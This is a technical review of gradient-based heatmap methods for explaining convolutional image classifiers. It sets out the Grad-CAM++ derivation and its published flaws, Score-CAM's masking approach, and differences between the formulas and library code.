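# Successors to Grad-CAM: Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM

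## Grad-CAM and the faults its successors set out to fix

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) shows which regions of an image led a convolutional neural network to assign the image to a particular class. It produces a heatmap, a coarse grid of numbers that software lays over the image as colour. For the class "dog", the warm colours should cover the regions the network used as evidence for a dog. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016), and it spread widely, partly because it needs no retraining and takes little more computation than running the network once.

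Between 2017 and 2021, four research groups each published a successor to Grad-CAM: Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM. All four still multiply the network's internal feature maps by weights and add them up, but each computes the weights differently from Grad-CAM. The family is still in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) proposes a newer method with the same general purpose and compares it with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM.

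### Feature maps, scores and gradients

A convolutional network classifies an image by passing it through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer contains many small filters, often several hundred. A filter slides across the grid of numbers from the layer below and computes one number at each location, called its activation, which is high where the patch under the filter matches the pattern the filter learned in training. The grid of activations from one filter is called a feature map, or channel. We write $A^k$ for channel $k$ and $A^k_{ij}$ for its activation at row $i$ and column $j$. Most networks then apply a rectifier, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$, which replaces negative values with zero.

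Filters in early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, while those in late layers respond to larger things, such as a snout or a wheel. The late layers also have a coarser grid, because the network shrinks the grid with depth. In VGG-16, which many of the papers on these methods use for their tests, the last convolutional layer has 512 channels, each a grid of 14 × 14 locations. For an input of 224 × 224 pixels, each location corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels.

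The layers after the last convolution combine the feature maps into one number per class, the class score $S^c$. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Some networks, such as ResNet and Inception, compute the scores by replacing each feature map with its mean (global average pooling) and feeding the means to a single linear layer. Others, such as VGG-16 and AlexNet, use a fully connected head, which consists of several dense layers with rectifiers between them.

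The gradient $\partial S^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the class score changes when one activation rises slightly and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes this gradient for every location in every channel in a single backward pass. Because the gradient describes the effect of a small change, it may not predict what would happen if the activation were removed. Two of the four successors are motivated by this limitation.

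### From CAM to Grad-CAM

The idea of a weighted sum of feature maps comes from class activation mapping, or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues set out in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). They start from a network with global average pooling, whose class score is

$$S^c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

Here $Z$ is the number of locations in a feature map and $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$ in the final linear layer. Since the order of the two sums does not matter, the same score is also

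$$S^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}M^c_{ij},\qquad M^c_{ij}=\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map. Zhou and colleagues set the bias term to zero, so the map's mean equals the class score exactly, and each cell holds its location's contribution to that score without approximation. Different classes give different maps for the same image. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

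CAM needs a single weight linking each channel to each class, which a network with a fully connected head doesn't have. To apply CAM to VGG-16 and AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers with an extra convolutional layer, pooling and a linear layer, then fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. Top-1 error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG-16 and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Perhaps a more serious problem than the lost accuracy is that the resulting maps explain the modified networks rather than the original ones.

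Grad-CAM removes the restriction by taking the channel weights from gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues define the weight of channel $k$ as the mean gradient over its locations, and the heatmap as the rectified weighted sum:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The averaging reduces each channel to one number, an estimate of how strongly the class score responds to that channel as a whole. The weighted sum then restores position, since each feature map records where its pattern occurs. The rectifier discards locations where the total is negative, on the reasoning that these probably belong to other classes. When Selvaraju and colleagues left the rectifier out, the error rate in locating objects on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Finally, bilinear interpolation enlarges the 14 × 14 grid to the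 size of the image, which smooths the heatmap but adds no information.

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Deeper layers capture more of the image's meaning, but the dense layers after the convolutional ones lose information about position.

In a network with global average pooling, such as ResNet, the Grad-CAM map at the last convolutional layer is the CAM map with its negative values removed. Differentiating the first formula above gives $\partial S^c/\partial A^k_{ij}=w_k^c/Z$ at every location, so the mean gradient has the same value and averaging loses no information. The constant $1/Z$ drops out when software rescales the heatmap for display. In VGG-16, the gradient varies by location within a channel, and averaging discards that variation.

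Some implementations of Grad-CAM do not follow the published formula. Lerma and Lucas, in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients* (2022), found some that average only the positive gradients and others that differentiate the probability after the softmax instead of the score before it. A comparison with "Grad-CAM" may therefore use one of these variants.

### What later authors found wrong

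The earliest complaint was that Grad-CAM can miss some objects when an image contains several of the same class. In *Grad-CAM++* (2017), Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues showed pictures of groups of dogs in which the Grad-CAM map leaves some of the dogs dark. They attribute this to the way Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient over all locations. Two dogs in different poses may activate different channels, and a channel active at only a few locations gets a small average gradient, so its dog appears faint in the weighted sum.

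The same authors object that Grad-CAM often highlights only "bits and parts" of even a single object, for instance a stretch of a snake instead of the whole animal. Selvaraju and colleagues had already seen this when they used their maps as a starting point for outlining objects. In one failure case, the map highlighted the faces of two people but missed their clothes, and the team suggested that the faces were the most distinctive part.

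Other criticisms concern the gradient itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Score-CAM* (2019) that gradients in deep networks are noisy and tend to vanish through saturation, where a score no longer responds to small changes in a feature it depends on. An important channel can then receive a weight near zero. They also describe a problem they call false confidence. In their example, the channel with the highest Grad-CAM weight among three raised the class score least when they showed the network only the region that channel highlights.

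The example covers only three channels of one image, and it treats the score of a masked image as the true measure of importance, which is Score-CAM's own assumption. Wang and colleagues also define Grad-CAM on the class probability. A probability close to 1 has almost no room to rise, so its gradient is small. Grad-CAM's published formula avoids this by using the score before the softmax, although rectifiers inside a fully connected head can still block gradients in either version. Desai and Ramaswamy, in *Ablation-CAM* (2020), also present their method as a response to criticism of gradient-based heatmaps, and it uses no gradients.

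The last complaint is about resolution. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *LayerCAM* that the final layer's small grid marks regions too roughly for tasks that need an object's position to the pixel. Selvaraju and colleagues had also noticed this problem in Grad-CAM, whose maps missed bicycles because the frames are too thin for a 14 × 14 grid. Earlier layers have finer grids, but they report that the maps get steadily worse towards the input. An early filter that detects edges responds to both a dog and the fence behind it, and Grad-CAM applies the same weight to both. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) adds another cause, "shattered" gradients, which fluctuate almost like noise after passing back through many layers.

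The choice of layer also affects how to interpret comparisons between methods. As Rao, Böhle and Schiele point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), a heatmap from the final layer explains only what the network does after that layer. This is much easier than tracing a decision back to the pixels, so a method may produce good heatmaps at the final layer because of the layer rather than the method.

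### Faithfulness and localization

Whether these complaints describe real faults depends on what a heatmap is for. It can be judged on localization, which is how well it covers the object people have labelled, or on faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the network used, regardless of what a person would expect to see.

Suppose a network recognizes boats by the water around them. A faithful heatmap for "boat" would then highlight the water. It would fail any test of whether it covers the boat, while a heatmap that filled the hull would pass despite being wrong about what the network uses.

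Something very like this happened in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition. Samek and Müller, in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describe a winning method that identified boats by the presence of water, trains by rails and horses by a copyright mark in the corner of the photograph. The classifier was a Fisher-vector model, an older technique, and not a convolutional network. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), tested the horse heatmap and confirmed that it was correct to highlight the mark instead of the animal. Cutting the mark out of horse pictures weakened the "horse" classification, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse".

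Convolutional networks take such shortcuts as well. The same team found one that recognized aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the image, because that padding was usually plain blue. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find that their network distinguished nurses from doctors by face and hairstyle, which a map covering the whole person would have hidden. After they balanced the sexes in the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

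A map that misses a dog or covers only half of a snake fails at localization. It is unfaithful only if the network used the parts that the map left dark, and it may not have. Lapuschkin and colleagues show a deep network that recognizes one ship by its wheelhouse and another by its sails or bow, so a map that highlights only the sails can be correct. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that agreement with labelled boxes may not reflect what caused a decision, and they propose separate measures of faithfulness. Rao and colleagues likewise object that box-based tests assume the network uses nothing outside the box.

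Saturation is a different kind of fault. If a channel that the score depends on gets a weight near zero, the map misrepresents the network, however tidy it looks. Finer maps are wanted mainly for localization. Jiang and colleagues want them for training systems to find or outline objects from whole-image labels alone, where the goal is the object's outline.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested for both properties. To measure faithfulness, they covered patches of an image one at a time and recorded how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between those changes and the Grad-CAM map was 0.254, compared with 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, a pixel-level gradient method. Grad-CAM's correlation was the highest of the three but still low.

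### The four successors

The dates below are those of first release, which came before formal publication for two of the methods. For example, Wang and colleagues posted Score-CAM in October 2019 and presented it at a workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2020. WACV is the Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision. Of the four methods, only *LayerCAM* (2021) appeared in a journal.

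| Method | Date | Authors | Venue | What replaces the mean gradient | Fault it claims to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | October 2017 | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | WACV 2018 | A weighted sum of the positive gradients | Several objects of one class not all shown; only part of an object shown |
| Score-CAM | October 2019 | Wang and colleagues | CVPR Workshops 2020 | The network's score for the image masked by the channel | Saturated and noisy gradients; false confidence |
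| Ablation-CAM | 2020 | Desai and Ramaswamy | WACV 2020 | The drop in class score after removal of the channel | Dependence on gradients |
| LayerCAM | June 2021 | Jiang and colleagues | *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing*, vol. 30 | A separate weight for each location, equal to its positive gradient | Coarse maps; poor maps from earlier layers |

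## Grad-CAM++: a weighted sum of positive gradients

Grad-CAM++ computes a channel's weight by dropping the negative gradients, multiplying each remaining gradient by its own coefficient, alpha, and adding up the results, whereas Grad-CAM averages all the gradients. Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced alpha to stop small objects from fading beside large ones, and most of their mathematics is about it. Later tests suggest that most of the gain over Grad-CAM comes from dropping the negative gradients and that alpha contributes little.

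### The argument from footprints

Chattopadhyay and colleagues start from an imaginary layer of three feature maps, each with 80 locations, where every activation is either 0 or 1. The maps are active at 15, 4 and 2 locations, respectively. The gradient of the class score is 1 at every active location and 0 everywhere else.

Averaging over all 80 locations gives Grad-CAM weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. Since every activation is 1, these weights are also the brightness of the three regions in the heatmap, provided the regions don't overlap. The largest region is 7.5 times as bright as the smallest, even though an active location in either affects the score equally.

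The example works only because it assumes the gradient is zero wherever the activation is zero. In real networks, an inactive location can have a large gradient, because the score would go up if the pattern appeared there. If the gradient were 1 at all 80 locations, every channel would get a Grad-CAM weight of 1 and nothing would fade. Global average pooling has this effect because its gradients are uniform across locations.

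The assumption holds for feature maps taken just before a rectifier, since a rectifier passes no gradient back where its input is negative. For maps taken after the rectifier, whether it holds depends on the next layers. In VGG-16 the next layer is max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 square and passes the gradient back only to that location, even if the whole square is inactive. A 14 × 14 map then has about 49 locations with a gradient, whatever the size of its footprint.

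### Deriving the coefficients

Grad-CAM++ defines the weight of channel $k$ as

$$w_k^c=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}^{kc}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

where $Y^c$ is some increasing function of the class score $S^c$, to be chosen later. There is one alpha for every location in every channel. If all the alphas were equal, the weight would be the average positive gradient times a constant.

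To find the alphas, Chattopadhyay and colleagues borrow the form of CAM's class score and require that

$$Y^c=\sum_k w_k^c\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

They then substitute the definition of $w_k^c$, leave out the ReLU for the rest of the derivation, and differentiate both sides with respect to a single activation $A^k_{ij}$:

$$\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\sum_{a,b}\alpha^{kc}_{ab}\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ab}}+\Big(\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}\Big)\alpha^{kc}_{ij}\frac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}$$

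Here $a$ and $b$ run over all locations in the channel. Differentiating once more removes the sum over the other alphas and leaves an equation with only $\alpha^{kc}_{ij}$ in it. Its solution is

$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc}=\frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}+\Big(\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}\Big)\dfrac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

Second and third derivatives are expensive to compute for every location in a deep network. Choosing $Y^c=\exp(S^c)$ avoids the cost. Write $g$ for the gradient of the class score $S^c$ at location $(i,j)$. A network of rectifiers, pooling and linear layers is linear in pieces, so the second derivative of $S^c$ is zero almost everywhere. The first three derivatives of the exponential are then $e^{S}g$, $e^{S}g^2$ and $e^{S}g^3$. The factor $e^S$ cancels, which leaves

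$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc}=\frac{g^2}{2g^2+g^3\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

The formula needs only ordinary gradients, squared and cubed, so Grad-CAM++ requires just one backward pass and takes about as much compute as Grad-CAM. Cai (2025) points out in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that powers of the gradient can replace higher derivatives only because of the exponential. The network must also be piecewise linear. If it used smooth activation functions instead of rectifiers, the second derivative of $S^c$ would no longer be zero, and the substitution would only be approximate.

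Dividing top and bottom by $g^2$ makes the formula much easier to read, as Lerma and Lucas showed:

$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc}=\frac{1}{2+g\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

Where the gradient is exactly zero, the original fraction is 0/0, and implementations set alpha to zero. Elsewhere, alpha depends only on the local gradient times the channel's total activation. If that product is small, alpha is about one half. If it is large and positive, alpha shrinks, so each location counts for less in a channel with a lot of activation.

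### The formula applied to the example

The three weights in the footprint example become equal with the alpha that Fernandez gives in *Source code for torchcam.methods.gradient*, part of a heatmap library for PyTorch. Where the gradient is 1, alpha is one divided by the sum of the channel's gradients, and elsewhere it is zero. The alphas for the three channels are then 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2, so each channel's weight is 1.

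The documentation puts an equals sign between this expression and the formula with second and third derivatives, but they differ. In the example, the derived formula gives 1/17, 1/6 and 1/4. The extra 2 in the denominator matters little for the largest footprint and a great deal for the smallest. In general, if a channel has $n$ active locations with activation 1 and gradient $g$, its weight is

$$w=\frac{ng}{2+ng}$$

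The size of $g$ determines how far this evens out the channels.

| Active locations | Grad-CAM, g = 1 | Grad-CAM++, g = 1 | Grad-CAM++, g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Ratio | 7.5 : 2 : 1 | 1.8 : 1.3 : 1 | 7 : 2 : 1 |

With a gradient of 1, Grad-CAM++ narrows the gap considerably but doesn't close it. With a gradient of 0.01, the weights are almost in Grad-CAM's proportions again. The change happens around $ng=2$. The weight levels off near 1 well above that value and is proportional to the footprint well below it. Whether Grad-CAM++ helps with small objects therefore depends partly on how large $ng$ is in trained networks, which has to be measured.

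### Problems with the derivation

Lerma and Lucas found several errors in the derivation. The most basic is that the condition on $Y^c$ cannot determine the alphas. It gives one equation per class, while the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 × 14 × 14 = 100,352 alphas. Almost any set of numbers, including a set of equal numbers, satisfies the equation when multiplied by the right constant.

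The derivation gets a unique answer by differentiating this equation as though the alphas were constants, but they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas illustrate the mistake with the equation $\alpha x=x^2$, whose solution is $\alpha=x$. Differentiating both sides while holding $\alpha$ fixed gives the wrong answer, $\alpha=2x$.

Even with constant alphas, the published derivative omits necessary cross-derivatives, because changing one activation generally changes the gradient at other locations and in other channels. With $Y^c=\exp(S^c)$, the cross-derivative between two activations is $e^{S^c}$ times the product of the gradients of $S^c$ with respect to them, so the omitted terms are of the same order as the second derivatives that the formula keeps.

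Lerma and Lucas also observe that linear terms do not affect second derivatives. Adding a linear function of the activations to $Y^c$ therefore leaves the alphas unchanged, yet the same alphas cannot satisfy both the old equation and the new one. In the footprint example with $g=1$, the right-hand side of the condition is about 16.9 times the left-hand side, which confirms that the alphas do not solve the equation they were derived from. A common factor would not alter the heatmap, though, because software rescales it.

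The last objection concerns the exponential. Chattopadhyay and colleagues justify it on the ground that $Y^c$ may be any smooth increasing function of the class score. In that case $\exp(\lambda S^c)$ is just as good for any positive $\lambda$, and Lerma and Lucas show that it leads to a different result:

$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc}=\frac{1}{2+\lambda g\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

This objection may matter more in practice than the others, because $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method evens out footprints. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, every alpha approaches one half. In the footprint example with $g=0.01$, setting $\lambda=100$ changes the ratio from 7 : 2 : 1 to 1.8 : 1.3 : 1, and a larger value makes the three weights nearly equal. Grad-CAM++ uses $\lambda=1$, but the derivation gives no reason to prefer that value.

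A formula with a faulty derivation could still work well, so the errors do not settle whether alpha improves the maps.

### Alpha in a trained network

Lerma and Lucas computed the alphas for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. For a sample image, most values of the product $g\sum A$ lay between −0.2 and 0.15, and the alphas ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53. (Products of −0.2 and 0.15 would give alphas of 0.56 and 0.47, so the two ranges do not match exactly.) They found a similar pattern for the other images they tried and for 10,000 images from ImageNetV2, a test set with the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

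These products are far below 2. A channel with 15 active locations and a gradient of 0.01 has a product of 0.15, which is at the top of the measured range, so the last column of the table is close to a realistic case. For most channels, Grad-CAM++ multiplies every positive gradient by roughly one half. Rescaling the heatmap then removes that constant, and the result is almost what Grad-CAM would give if it averaged only positive gradients.

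These ranges leave out outliers, however, which may matter. A channel contributes a lot to the heatmap when it has strong activations and large positive gradients. The product is then also large, so alpha falls well below one half. The alphas of the few channels that dominate the map are therefore more informative about it than a typical alpha.

In the sample image, outlying values of alpha reached −83.78 and 42.94, and over the 10,000 images the extremes were about −1.4 million and 559,000. Such values arise when the product is very close to −2, which makes the denominator nearly zero. Lerma and Lucas call the formula numerically unstable and see no theoretical reason to give any location such importance.

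The instability probably does little harm to the published method, though. Activations are never negative after a rectifier, so the product can be near −2 only if the gradient is negative. Grad-CAM++ replaces negative gradients with zero, so even a huge alpha is multiplied by zero. For positive gradients, alpha lies between 0 and 1/2. The extreme values can still affect the heatmap if software reads the feature maps before the rectifier, where the total activation may be negative, or uses the alphas in some other way.

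### Dropping the negative gradients

If the alphas are nearly constant, the remaining difference between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ is the ReLU on the gradients. Grad-CAM also uses a ReLU, but applies it after adding up the channels. Suppose a channel has a gradient of +1 at half its locations and −1 at the other half. Grad-CAM averages these to zero and the channel disappears from the map. With only the positive gradients, the average is one half and the channel stays. Lerma and Lucas mention one intuition for ignoring negative gradients, which is that they mark places showing features of another class, such as a cat when the target is "dog".

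Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the ReLU by removing it. They measured Average Drop, the mean percentage of confidence that the network loses when an explanation map replaces the original image, so a lower value is better. An explanation map is a copy of the image with everything outside the highlighted region darkened. On the VOC 2007 image set, Grad-CAM++ without the ReLU had an Average Drop of 32.43%, compared with 28.54% for Grad-CAM, so the alphas on their own gave a worse result than a plain average. With the ReLU, Grad-CAM++ did better than Grad-CAM.

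Without the ReLU, the sum includes the unstable alphas at negative gradients, and even moderate negative gradients get larger alphas (above one half) than positive ones do. This imbalance may explain part of the poor score, so the test doesn't isolate what positive gradients contribute. It shows that the ReLU is necessary when the alphas are used, but not whether positive gradients would work as well with no alphas at all.

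Lerma and Lucas addressed the second question by comparing Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM with positive gradients, which they had already found in some software under the name Grad-CAM. They used VGG-16 and the 4,219 ImageNetV2 images for which it gave the correct class a probability above 0.5. They multiplied each image by each method's heatmap, fed the results back to the network and divided one method's probability for the correct class by the other's. They call the geometric mean of these ratios relative performance. A value above 1 means that, overall, the first method's heatmaps preserve more of the network's confidence in the correct class. They ran the comparison twice, once with gradients of the class score and once with gradients of the softmax probability.

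| Comparison | Gradients of the class score | Gradients of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM with positive gradients against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM with positive gradients | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Grad-CAM++ outperformed Grad-CAM by about a quarter, and Grad-CAM with positive gradients achieved most of that gain without any alphas. Lerma and Lucas conclude that Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM with positive gradients are practically equivalent. The evidence for this is strong when the methods use gradients of the probability. In that case, the logarithm of the ratio between their results had a standard deviation of only 0.11, so the results were close on most individual images as well as on average.

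With gradients of the class score, which Grad-CAM's published formula uses, positive gradients accounted for roughly 70% of the average gain over Grad-CAM on the logarithmic scale, compared with about 90% with gradients of the probability. A likely reason is that a confident network's probability has a small gradient, which makes the product $g\sum A$ smaller and pushes the alphas closer to one half. With the class score, the standard deviation was 0.41 on the same scale, so a difference by a factor of 1.5 in either direction was not unusual for a single image.

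The comparison covers one network and one set of images, and Lerma and Lucas suggest repeating it with others. It also relies on darkened images, which test faithfulness imperfectly. Lerma and Lucas reply that methods with similar heatmaps will get similar scores on any such test, even a flawed one. That is true, but similar average scores do not guarantee similar heatmaps, and they published only one example image comparing the heatmaps directly.

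Dropping negative gradients also has a drawback. If the feature maps contain no negative values, every term in a Grad-CAM++ heatmap is zero or positive, so evidence against a class can never cancel evidence for it. Cai illustrates this problem with a photograph of a cat and a dog, using several methods to explain the class "flower", which the network ranks as least likely. He argues that a good explanation should not focus on either animal. He includes Grad-CAM++ among the methods in which the ability to locate objects is mistaken for the ability to explain a decision.

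### Different formulas in software

Not all libraries compute the published Grad-CAM++ formula. The Keras library tf-keras-vis adds a step after computing the alphas, dividing them by their sum within each channel so that they add up to 1 (*Source code for tf_keras_vis.gradcam_plus_plus*).

In the footprint example, this extra division changes the alphas to 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 and gives the three channels equal weights for any value of $g$, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted. The weights are equal because each is now an average over the locations that have a gradient, whereas Grad-CAM averages over all 80 locations. The argument that nearly constant alphas reduce Grad-CAM++ to Grad-CAM with positive gradients no longer applies in general, because the number of locations with a gradient can differ between channels. It still applies approximately where that number is the same for every channel,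 as it is after the rectifier in VGG-16.

The same step brings the instability back, because the sum includes the alphas at negative gradients, which the published method ignores. In a VGG-16 channel with 49 non-zero gradients, the alphas normally add up to about 24. A single alpha of −84, the lowest in Lerma and Lucas' sample image, would make the sum negative and reverse the sign of the channel's weight.

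Fernandez's PyTorch code has no such step, but it differs from the published formula in another way. It multiplies each cubed gradient by the activation at the same location and then adds up the products, while the formula multiplies the cubed gradient at one location by the sum of all the activations. Both give the same result in the footprint example, where the gradient is the same at every active location, but their results differ when the gradient varies.

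The version with a copyright notice for 2020–2023 also seems to have a programming error. To avoid dividing by zero, the code selects the locations with a non-zero gradient and divides their squared gradients by the denominator in place. In PyTorch, such a selection is a copy, so the division doesn't change the original array, which the code then uses. If this reading is right, the weight is the sum of the cubed positive gradients. In the footprint example, that gives 15 : 4 : 2, the same ratio as Grad-CAM.

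*Smooth Grad-CAM++* (Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues, 2019), a variant of Grad-CAM++, tries to reduce noise in the gradients. It adds random noise to several copies of the image, averages the derivatives over the copies and uses the averages to compute the alphas and weights. The evidence is heatmaps for a few images. The paper's formula for alpha does not match the one in Grad-CAM++, because it has the first derivative in the numerator instead of the second.

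The difference is large. If no noise is added and powers of the gradient replace the higher derivatives, the printed formula gives $\alpha=1/\big(g(2+g\sum A)\big)$. Multiplying by a positive gradient $g$ cancels the $g$ outside the inner parentheses, so the weight becomes roughly half the number of locations with a positive gradient, however large the gradients are. The printed formula is probably a misprint. Fernandez restores the second derivative in his version and labels the change a personal correction.

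### Later work on the formula

Lerma and Lucas thought the idea of weighting each location might be worth saving, but that it needed a new formula that was properly justified and stable. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and the original formula remains in use. *MalariAI* (2026), a system that finds and classifies malaria parasites in blood images, uses it with squared and cubed gradients to produce a heatmap for each parasite. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on class activation maps, still credits the weighted combination of positive derivatives with better maps when an image contains several objects.

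Researchers who want to use second derivatives have mostly built new methods instead of fixing alpha. Cai's ShapleyCAM uses the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives, including the cross-derivatives that Grad-CAM++ leaves out. It treats the locations of the feature maps as players in a cooperative game, with the network's output as the payoff, and divides that payoff among them using the Shapley value, a standard rule for doing so. Computing the Shapley value exactly would take too many runs of the network, so Cai approximates the output with a second-order Taylor expansion, for which the value has a simple formula. SSG-CAM, another method in Eshghi and colleagues' review, smooths second-order gradients and uses a search algorithm to choose and combine layers.

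The most recent of these methods is ADAPT-CAM, from Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. It also has a coefficient called alpha, but one for each channel instead of one for each location. For channel $k$, the method adds up the squared gradients to get $E_k$, and adds up the size of a second-order term times the activation to get $Q_k$. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the coefficient is

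$$\alpha_k=\Big(1+\lambda\frac{Q_k}{E_k}\Big)^{-p}$$

A channel whose gradient changes quickly as the activations change has a large $Q_k$ and gets a smaller coefficient, because its gradient is a less reliable measure of the channel's contribution. Computing the second-order term requires one extra backward pass. Since neither $E_k$ nor $Q_k$ can be negative, the coefficient stays between 0 and 1, whereas the Grad-CAM++ alpha can grow without bound. ADAPT-CAM also estimates $\lambda$ and $p$ separately for every image, while the choice of exponential in Grad-CAM++ in effect fixes $\lambda$ at 1.

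Sahar and colleagues do not try to correct for differences in footprint size, so their coefficient is an alternative to the Grad-CAM++ alpha rather than a fix for it. Like alpha, it depends on the output function, because they differentiate the probability after the softmax. In a ReLU network, the softmax is then the only source of curvature, as the exponential is in Grad-CAM++.

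## Score-CAM: weights from the scores of masked images

Score-CAM computes channel weights without gradients. It uses each feature map as a mask on the input image, runs the network on the masked image, and gives the channel a high weight if the class score is high. Wang and colleagues thought the gradient itself was the problem, so they removed it instead of changing how to combine its values, as Grad-CAM++ had done.

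### The case against gradients

The Score-CAM paper first criticizes Grad-CAM's use of gradients because they can be noisy and can saturate. As evidence of noise, it shows a heatmap of gradients at the input pixels. Those gradients have passed back through every layer, whereas Grad-CAM's pass only through the layers after the last convolution and are then averaged. In a ResNet, the Grad-CAM weights for the class score are the weights of the final linear layer times a constant, so they can't be noisy or saturated. The criticism is stronger for networks with a fully connected head, such as VGG-16.

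The second complaint is false confidence, where a channel with a high Grad-CAM weight may contribute little to the score. Wang and colleagues picked channels at random, showed the network only the region each one highlighted, and measured how far the class score rose above that of a blank image. In their example, three channels have Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, but the region highlighted by the first, a head, raised the score least. They suggest that the cause may be averaging the gradients or vanishing gradients.

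However, Wang and colleagues compare only the weights, while Grad-CAM adds up weights multiplied by activations. A channel with a weight of 0.035 and a peak activation of 1 therefore adds less to the heatmap than one with a weight of 0.021 and a peak of 10. Their example does not show that the Grad-CAM heatmap ranked the three regions wrongly.

### From feature map to heatmap

Score-CAM turns the measurement from that example into a method. For an image $X$ and a class $c$, the steps are:

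1. Run the network on $X$ and store the feature maps $A^k$ of the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image, then rescale it so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The result is the mask $H^k$.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, pixel by pixel. Pixels stay as they are where the mask is 1, disappear where it is 0 and fade in between.
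4. Run the network on the masked image and subtract the score of a baseline image $X_b$.
5. Convert the differences into weights with a softmax over the channels, so that the weights add up to 1.
6. Add up the original feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and apply a ReLU.

Writing $U$ for the enlargement and $f^c$ for the network's output for class $c$, steps 2 and 4 are

$$H^k=\frac{U(A^k)-\min U(A^k)}{\max U(A^k)-\min U(A^k)},\qquad s_k=f^c(X\odot H^k)-f^c(X_b)$$

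and steps 5 and 6 are

$$w_k^c=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Wang and colleagues set the baseline image to zero. They first subtract an average colour from every image, so zero is a mid-grey rather than black.

The weight depends on the channel only through its mask. The network recomputes every channel from the masked image, so $s_k$ measures how well the visible region supports the class and does not isolate channel $k$'s contribution. Suppose one channel responds to dog snouts and another to a pattern that counts against "dog", and both are active in the same places to the same relative degree. Their masks are identical, so Score-CAM gives them equal weights, while Grad-CAM could give one a positive weight and the other a negative weight.

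The rescaling in step 2 also discards the strength of the activations, so a channel that barely responds to the image gets a mask as bright as the strongest channel's. Step 6 restores strength by using the original feature maps, but this makes the heatmap depend on each channel's arbitrary scale. Multiplying one channel's activations by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights for that channel by 10 would leave the network's output unchanged for every image. The Grad-CAM map would not change either, because the channel's gradient would be ten times smaller. In Score-CAM, the channel's mask and weight would stay the same, so the channel would count ten times as much in the heatmap.

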